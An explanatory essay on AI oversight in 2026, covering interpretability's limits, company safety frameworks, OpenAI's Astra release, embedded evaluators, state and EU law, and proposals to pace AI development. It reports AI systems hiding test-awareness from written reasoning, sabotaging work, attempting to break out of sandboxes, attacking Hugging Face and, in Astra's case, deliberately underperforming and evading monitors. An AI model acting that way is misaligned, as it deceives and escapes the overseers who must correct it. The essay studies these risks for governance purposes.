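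Other developers use some of the same tools. Google researchers reported in January 2026 that their work on probes had informed the probes Google uses to detect misuse of its public Gemini models. These look for dangerous requests from users more than for hidden aims in the model. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up trying to understand models completely. Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains that the team now picks problems where it can measure success on current models. One of his reasons was that simple steering had worked better than complicated methods in Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet.

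OpenAI has relied heavily on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Reading this reasoning is easier than interpreting activations and can catch many problems. But a model may omit something from it, as Opus 4.6 sometimes did when it took a situation for a test.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

Autoencoders are necessary only if neurons are too hard to interpret directly, and several researchers now doubt that neurons are. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described about as compactly with neurons as with autoencoder features.

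Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that this view was a mistake. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape that both share.

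Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, the essay also estimates that about 90% in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Three years earlier, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

On this account, much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons that start responding to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might conclude that it combined unrelated things.

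Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. The rise from 1.7% therefore comes partly from a change in what was measured. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

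Later studies support part of Cammarata's argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention the name, so older methods would have made the neuron look more confusing than it is.

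They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, which mostly represent related concepts. A fact can therefore be readable even though no single neuron holds it.

The number of neurons is a separate problem. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a few neurons matter for any given word. In one model, keeping the strongest 7.8% made predictions only 2.9% worse. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per word as the smallest.

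These results are compatible. Most neurons may have a function that can be described, but it can still be very hard to work out what hundreds of thousands of them do together, just as a legal code can be hard to understand even when most of its words are clear. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's seem to differ so much partly because one concerns the whole model and the other single neurons.

Readable neurons would save time for a developer in a hurry, because they are available as soon as training ends, without anyone having to train an autoencoder or collect labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods can, but neurons usually detect harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

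### Whether interpretability can arrive in time

In 2025, Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He wanted a check-up for AI, something like an MRI scan, that would be highly likely to reveal many kinds of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He bet strongly that this would exist within five to ten years (by 2030–2035), but he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

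By Amodei's own dates, the dangerous systems could arrive several years before the scan. He hoped to narrow this gap with more research and with restrictions on selling chips to China. The restrictions might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and they could spend part of it on interpretability. He pointed out that within a single year, researchers had gone from being unable to trace a model's thoughts to being able to trace some of them.

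Nanda (2025) doubts that a few more years would be enough. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he agrees that behaviour tests are deeply flawed but argues that internal methods have equally basic problems. The hardest problem is proving that something is absent. Researchers who find a mechanism for deception have learned something definite, but if they find none, they may have missed one. Nanda asks how much of a model they would have to understand to be sure, and whether even 99.99% would be enough. One reply to the essay estimated that published explanations account for at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain.

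Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thinks neither kind of method will reach this for AI far more capable than people, unless there is a breakthrough. He would combine many imperfect checks, and he values interpretability mainly because its errors should differ from those of the other methods. He thinks this combination could add a lot of safety for the less capable systems that come first, although interpretability would not be his first choice. He considers reading a model's written reasoning an easier place to start.

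Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Amodei never claimed that interpretability was the only reliable method, and Nanda corrected his essay to acknowledge this. But they disagree about what extra time would achieve. If Amodei is right, slowing AI by two years could give researchers enough time to build a working scan. If Nanda is right, two more years would improve the combination of checks but leave it well short of reliable.

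Nanda makes one large exception, for AI systems that do research. He cannot predict what would happen if thousands of them worked on interpretability, and he thinks this could well happen before AI far surpasses people. AI models already do some of this work, such as labelling features, conducting audits and judging transcripts. Their help could let interpretability keep pace with capability. It also creates a circular problem, because the verbaliser in a natural language autoencoder starts as a copy of the model being examined, and a judge from the same model family may share that model's faults.

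Progress since both essays favours Amodei's view of interpretability's usefulness over Nanda's. In early 2025, interpretability had scarcely featured in decisions about real models, and it is now a regular part of Anthropic's assessments. On reliability, the progress favours Nanda, because the tools still can't establish that a fault is absent and 2027 is less than a month away.

### Could a model pass or fail such a check today?

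To judge how much a pass means, a developer needs to know how often the check finds a fault when there is one. Success rates on deliberately planted faults give a rough idea. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden aim, and that a check finds such aims 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden aim, and the check misses 58 of them. The 900 sound models also pass, so 58 of the 958 models that pass have a hidden aim, or about 6%, compared with 10% before the check.

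The one-in-ten figure is invented, and newer tools probably find more than 42% of planted aims. But nobody knows how often any tool finds aims that arise naturally, so nobody can calculate how much evidence a pass provides.

A pass would also become less meaningful if companies had to get one. A company whose model failed could train it further until it passed. That training might remove the fault, or it might only change the activations so that the probe no longer detected it. To tell the difference, the company would need a second check that it had never used in training. Amodei himself argued in 2025 that it was too early to require such scans by law, because it was not clear what the law should specify.

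Developers learn more when a model fails an examination of its internals than when it passes. If suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested makes it sabotage its work much more often, the developer can tell that its ordinary test results are too optimistic, even without a complete theory of the model. This could still be a false alarm, but investigating for a week would do far less harm than deploying a model with such a fault.

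Today's tools for examining a model's internals are good enough to justify delaying a release for investigation, but not to justify approving one. Anthropic already runs the suppression experiments that a rule for delaying releases would need. Before the next experiment, it could state how large an increase in serious misbehaviour would stop a release, and which safeguards or repairs would allow the release to go ahead.

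## Who can hold a model back

At present, the company that built a model nearly always decides whether the results of an examination justify delaying its release. The leading developers have published rules for making this decision, called safety frameworks. Most of these rules are voluntary, and the companies can change them.

### How a safety framework works

Under the framework, a company first names an ability that would make a model dangerous. It then tests each new model for that ability and, if a model has it, must put certain safeguards in place before going further. The framework also names who judges the test results and the safeguards.

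OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. OpenAI may release such a model only with strong safeguards. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. Such a model could do serious harm before its release, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development too. Until it has worked out what those should be, its rule is to "halt further development".

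At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives who are responsible for sales also decide whether a model is too dangerous to sell. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Top management can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) normally gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff. They must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

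A threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic found this hard in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy at the time required extra work on misalignment once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this line, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's risk of sabotage anyway. This was sensible, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous should act as though it is, but the company also decides how much doubt triggers the precaution.

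Later that month, Anthropic stopped setting lists of safeguards for future models in advance, because it had found them too rigid. It now asks for something close to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Such an argument can address dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the list. However, outsiders may never agree on whether an argument is strong enough, whereas they can check fairly easily whether a company has installed a particular control.

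### Where loss of control comes in

OpenAI's thresholds mostly concern what people could do with a model. They cover loss of control mainly under self-improvement, where a model is Critical if it amounts to "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The threshold also applies if, for several months, AI research moves so fast that a generation of progress, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

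Several other abilities matter more directly to loss of control, including working alone for long stretches, resisting shutdown and undermining safeguards. OpenAI studies these, but none has its own threshold for halting development. A risk qualifies for a threshold only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that tests can measure it. This criterion is reasonable because staff can't apply a threshold to a risk they can't measure, but it leaves the least understood abilities without one.

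OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It treats loss of control as a separate risk and grades models in three tiers. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. At the third, monitoring can no longer reliably show whether the model is escaping human control. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory, and the third includes no instruction as direct as the order to halt development.

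A model reaches the first of Anthropic's two relevant thresholds when people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive systems, and it could plausibly sabotage work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a "strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage" of this kind. Anthropic promises to describe its own models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in regular risk reports. It also expects to follow its own recommendation, but does not guarantee this because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

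A model reaches the second threshold, on automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and further acceleration looks likely. Twice as fast means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, so a year at double speed brings an 81-fold one (9 × 9).

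METR's October estimate of about double the earlier pace puts Anthropic close to this threshold. It doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, because the estimate is uncertain and Anthropic could reasonably compare the present with a different period. Anthropic also revised the definition in July. If AI tools only keep overall progress steady by offsetting a slowdown from other causes, the threshold isn't met, however much the tools contribute. These judgements give a company that would rather not cross a threshold plenty of room to argue that it hasn't.

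OpenAI's version requires a fivefold speed-up, so Anthropic's will probably apply much earlier. But once OpenAI's version applies, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic mainly has to explain its reasoning and, if it redacts much of the explanation, let outsiders review it. It has promised to delay only in particular circumstances.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's threshold comes too late and that nobody can measure its indicators. It proposes halting when METR's time horizon, measured by an independent body, reaches two months, or about 330 hours of full-time work. If the time horizon was 27 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 330 hours about 13 months later, around the end of 2027. A company would find it much harder to dispute a single number from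 an outside body, but METR would first need tasks that take a person two months.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also covers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. When a model reaches one of the framework's main thresholds, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extends this review to large-scale internal use. This is an advantage over rules that apply only from public release, but here too the company reviews its own safety case.

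### How the promises to stop changed

Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, in September 2023, that it would pause if necessary. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company set out the safeguards it would need at each level of capability, and would stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy on 24 February 2026 that no longer included this promise.

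Anthropic says it withdrew the promise because the overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if it stopped while careless rivals continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before it had to choose whether to stop.

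It now makes two conditional promises to delay, which apply to models at the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

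Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is where the 2013 race model predicts the most danger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it hasn't promised to. The first promise may also be hard to trigger, because companies rarely have clear evidence about models their rivals keep secret.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. In a second post, he adds that many people relied on the old promises for important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

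Anthropic was therefore entitled to change its policy, but the critics are right that the change had a downside. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one firm's caution slows its rivals only if its commitment is convincing. After February, rivals have good reason to doubt Anthropic's next commitment.

The new policy is stricter in one respect. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because other companies' models would impose much of the same risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve, as well as the chief executive. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

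OpenAI added its own exception for rivals in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model rated Critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. Several experts praised OpenAI for publishing the framework voluntarily, but others criticized the changes.

OpenAI reasons that its safeguards achieve less once another developer has released an equally dangerous model without them. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to stay more protective than that developer. But if each company only has to be slightly more careful than the least careful one, standards can fall a long way without anyone breaking a rule.

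### The Astra case

OpenAI's rule on Critical models had its first real test in the summer of 2026. On 25 July, a few days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the company might already have crossed its Critical threshold. OpenAI had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a new model that had played no part in the attack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

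| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient |
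| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The two-week pause was a response to the attack and covered reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. The possible Critical rating led to a separate, narrower pause, which covered only the work on Astra that fell short of the new requirements. A significant amount of that work was still paused on 18 August.

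OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the final rating. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. During the test, the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer after the browser opened a single file, and it combined several flaws to gain full control of a well-protected operating system.

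OpenAI restricted its own use of Astra before releasing it. It isolated the model's work more strictly from the internet and the company's internal networks, and encrypted saved copies of the model. Staff could use Astra as a coding agent only after it passed an alignment test, and at first only under restrictions. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra whenever it used tools. Fast classifiers check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to slower, more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

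Astra itself also behaved better in tests than GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used tricks to get round its safeguards, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI then gave both models the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack, without their normal safeguards against hacking. Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of failures does not prove a model is reliable, partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

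OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI notes that it found this mostly by telling the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks fewer safety restrictions overall. But monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified the release, and Astra is better at evading it than the previous model. This ability is close to the second tier for loss of control in OpenAI's governance framework, although that tier requires a model to evade detection reliably.

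Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads "halt". Work on Astra slowed but never stopped. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework actually requires a halt, but only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which it can do itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out after the 2025 revision that the company hadn't yet worked out what it would do about Critical models. OpenAI was still defining the requirements in August 2026, when it already had a model that needed to meet them. It rated Astra Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post.

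The framework still made a difference. Astra came out 27 days after the first warning, with much more monitoring than before, and OpenAI says its new security standards caused great cost and delays to its research. OpenAI also staged the release. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

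The delay was short enough for a company to bear even in a close race. If the safeguards had taken a year, OpenAI would have faced a much harder choice, and nobody knows what it would have done. It has since said it needs a broader approach than the current framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for each stage, beginning with isolated environments during research.

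### Inspectors inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside inspector who works inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee. In September, Amodei proposed that all AI companies have them. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this kind of access, and compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

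OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit that develops tools for understanding AI systems. Each works on site within a scope agreed with OpenAI, under rules for handling conflicts of interest and disputes. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

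Placing an inspector inside an AI company is a real improvement on testing its model over the internet and sending it a questionnaire. An inspector on site can find out whether a monitor was switched on or whether anyone followed up an alert. Someone whose job was to ask such questions might have understood the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face.

Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can restrict or close a bank, embedded evaluators work at the company's invitation and can't stop a training run or a release. They can influence a decision mainly by persuading staff or publishing something embarrassing, so the company's redactions matter a great deal. Even a short redaction can remove the main reason for a conclusion, and Anthropic had already cut most of the best evidence from METR's October assessment.

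Publication and outside review can also come too late to affect a decision. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model at the automated-research threshold and omits a lot of important information, or if the trust requests it. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment within 30 days, by which time Anthropic may already have acted. The company says it will try to move towards having the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report. That would make the review much more useful, because objections are easier to act on before a decision.

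According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 advocates similar steps across the industry. Advocacy doesn't give inspectors a right to enter a company that refuses them, or to hold back a model once they are inside.

### Whether the law lets anyone block a model

American state AI laws mostly require companies to disclose information, while the European Union goes further. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the Californian and New York laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois one.

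| Rule | Status | Main requirements | Can an outsider block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Similar, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
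| EU code for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Assessing risks and keeping them acceptable | Yes, under the AI Act |

Amodei, whose company supported the three state laws, describes them as transparency legislation. None of them requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The penalties are also small relative to the companies' revenue. New York's law starts to apply at $500 million in yearly revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of that amount.

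California's SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. But companies choose which promises to put in that framework. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for the law, while its rule about halting development is in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also uses a separate document for the law's requirements. California therefore probably can't use this provision to enforce either company's strongest promises.

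The documents written for the law cover smaller disasters. OpenAI's governance framework applies to incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, while its Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can sign the code of practice to show that they comply with it. Under the Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover. These powers apply from August 2026. They are the clearest legal means for anyone outside a company to stop a model, but developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release.

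Bollinger and colleagues think current governance approaches are poorly suited to loss of control. Risk-based rules depend on someone foreseeing the harm, and experience-based rules depend on people having a chance to correct their mistakes. Recalls share the second problem, since they work only if withdrawing the model ends the danger.

The US government used a different power, export controls, to force Fable 5 offline in June. Export controls are a poor basis for safety decisions because they gave Anthropic no safety standard to meet or dispute.

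### A government power to block

Amodei wants Congress to give the government the power to block the release of frontier models that pose an unacceptable risk. He compares these models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they can carry passengers. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. A government agency could do the testing, or it could license and inspect private organisations that do. The power would cover only those four risks, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His November outline for legislation adds embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development.

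Such decisions would be open to dispute because the science of AI risk assessment is immature. Aviation regulators can measure how often a part fails and compare the result with decades of accident records. Testers of a frontier model have no comparable record, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. A company whose model was blocked could often make a reasonable case that the government was wrong. An official who wanted to punish a company could also use a real but inconclusive test result as an excuse.

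This is a serious objection, but it also applies to the present arrangement, in which companies make these disputable decisions and benefit from going ahead. With Astra, OpenAI defined the safeguards, judged whether they were good enough and sold the model. A regulator would have to rely on the same imperfect evidence but would not gain from the sale. It would need the same access as the company's staff, though, or it would know less about the model than the people it was overruling.

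A power to delay would be easier to justify than a power to ban, because current tests can justify an investigation even when they can't show whether a model is safe. The regulator could hold the release for a few weeks, publish its reasons and have outsiders investigate. If the regulator turned out to be wrong, the company would lose a few weeks rather than a product.

Blocking a release would do little about models that companies keep for themselves. A regulator with power only over public releases could not have stopped most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Amodei's proposal refers to blocking "deployment". If that includes a company's own use of a model, a regulator could intervene inside the company, where loss of control may well begin, but it would then be deciding which tools the company's researchers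 may use.

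## Slowing the pace of development

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. If a regulator only blocks one dangerous model, its developer can still work on the next one at full speed. Most pacing proposals restrict either the models or the computing power that researchers may use, and some make further progress depend on evidence of safety.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should stop training it and similar models. Other developers would be told of the failure and would stop similar work too. They would all resume once they had analysed the ability and taken adequate precautions. The scheme could rely on public pressure alone, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor or law.

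Alaga and Schuett left open which test results should trigger a pause and warned that rivals who agree to pause together might break competition law. Both problems remain. Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, it restricted its own work, but no agreement required its rivals to do the same.

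### Waiting periods

During a waiting period, a developer could test a new model but not use it to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a government agency extend this substantially. The rule would apply to frontier models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how this could operate. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights, and the wait starts then. If the developer later changes the weights, the code no longer matches, so it can't test one model and use another. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some faults, such as those of agent swarms, take longer to find. Until it ends, staff could use that version only for safety testing. In an emergency,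 the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already doing damage.

A developer could try to avoid the wait by describing a large improvement as a small one, which annawang would penalize. It could also run the new model on computers the auditor doesn't know about. Or it could release the model, let an outside firm do the research with it, and take back the results. An auditor would therefore have to look at what agents are doing and decide whether it counts as capability research.

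*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), written by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in the week after the July statement, proposes a longer delay. Companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier for their own research. The public would probably get each model before the company's researchers could build with it, the reverse of what happens now. A misaligned model would also have to wait nine months for a chance to tamper with its successor. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly have less reason to object to this rule, because it will slow research very little if they are right.

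### Caps on research computing

A cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how to enforce one:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and which model it used.
2. Staff and AI models sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Work that helps both safety and capability counts as capability research.
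3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research.
4. An independent auditor checks the figures.

In one example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities from 66% to 20% and raises the share used to serve customers from about a fifth to about half.

The company could cheat by labelling capability research as something else or by renting chips elsewhere. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company with a 15% cap might be using 21%, or two-fifths more than the rule allows. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also considers such limits fairly easy to game. A cap would weaken over time even without cheating, as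 AI gets better at choosing experiments and so learns more from the same chips.

Accounting for how companies use their compute may be more useful than the cap itself. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues that nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips depends on this accounting. A company could use unmonitored chips to break a waiting period or a training ban as easily as a cap. Embedded evaluators could do much of the checking.

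### Minimum shares for safety work

The AI Futures Project has also suggested minimum shares of computing power: 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because many projects are both. The group therefore proposes requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. If a company used that share for capability research, it would pay for all of the work while its rivals also benefited.

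Publication could make the safety experiments less relevant, because companies don't want to reveal the methods behind their best models and might run the experiments on older or simpler ones. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, allow some redactions, and raise the share once the arrangement was producing useful safety work.

The customers' share has loopholes too. An outside firm could use a company's model to produce training data and sell it back, or the company could train on its customers' conversations. The group would ban both and rely on auditors and whistleblowers to catch violations.

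Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking the computing power from customers and using most of it early cuts the chance to 51%. Among the rules he tested, those that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. However, the regulator in this model cannot delay a capability for long or take much computing power from customers. In his earlier model, which allowed a long slowdown, the chance fell to 4.1%.

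### Progress that depends on a safety case

A safety case can also limit how fast a company develops AI. The company has to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors find the argument weak, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk from everything a company planned to do over the coming months, and the government would set a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. If three companies each ran this risk for 18 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 42% (1 − 0.99^54). This is close to the group's estimate that the United States could reduce the risk to about 40% while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. These figures are illustrative guesses,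 and the group admits the ceiling is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Companies would have a strong incentive to lobby the assessors. They could also train a model to look safer than it is, or withhold results that count against it.

### A full pause

The AI Futures Project's simplest option is to make companies use their computing power only to serve customers and leave the rest idle. This is easier to enforce than a cap on training, because any training would break the rule. Companies could still stockpile training data and make existing models cheaper to run. The group meant this as a stopgap.

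Lifland (2026) goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks the United States should resume research only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, and then go as slowly as it can without losing to China.

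Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that powerful AI has great benefits, that people can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

### How much time the measures would buy

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. In the passage on the delay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he added that no incident had prompted it.

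The next day, Lifland published estimates of what such measures would achieve. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's (2026) rough estimate for a computing cap, from a blog version of the proposal described above.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
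| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| One training run delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 15% cap on research computing from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Delaying a training run by six weeks does little to slow development because research continues in the meantime. Staff and their AI agents keep finding better methods, so the run produces a better model than it would have six weeks earlier. The company's only setback is a one-time loss of the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks.

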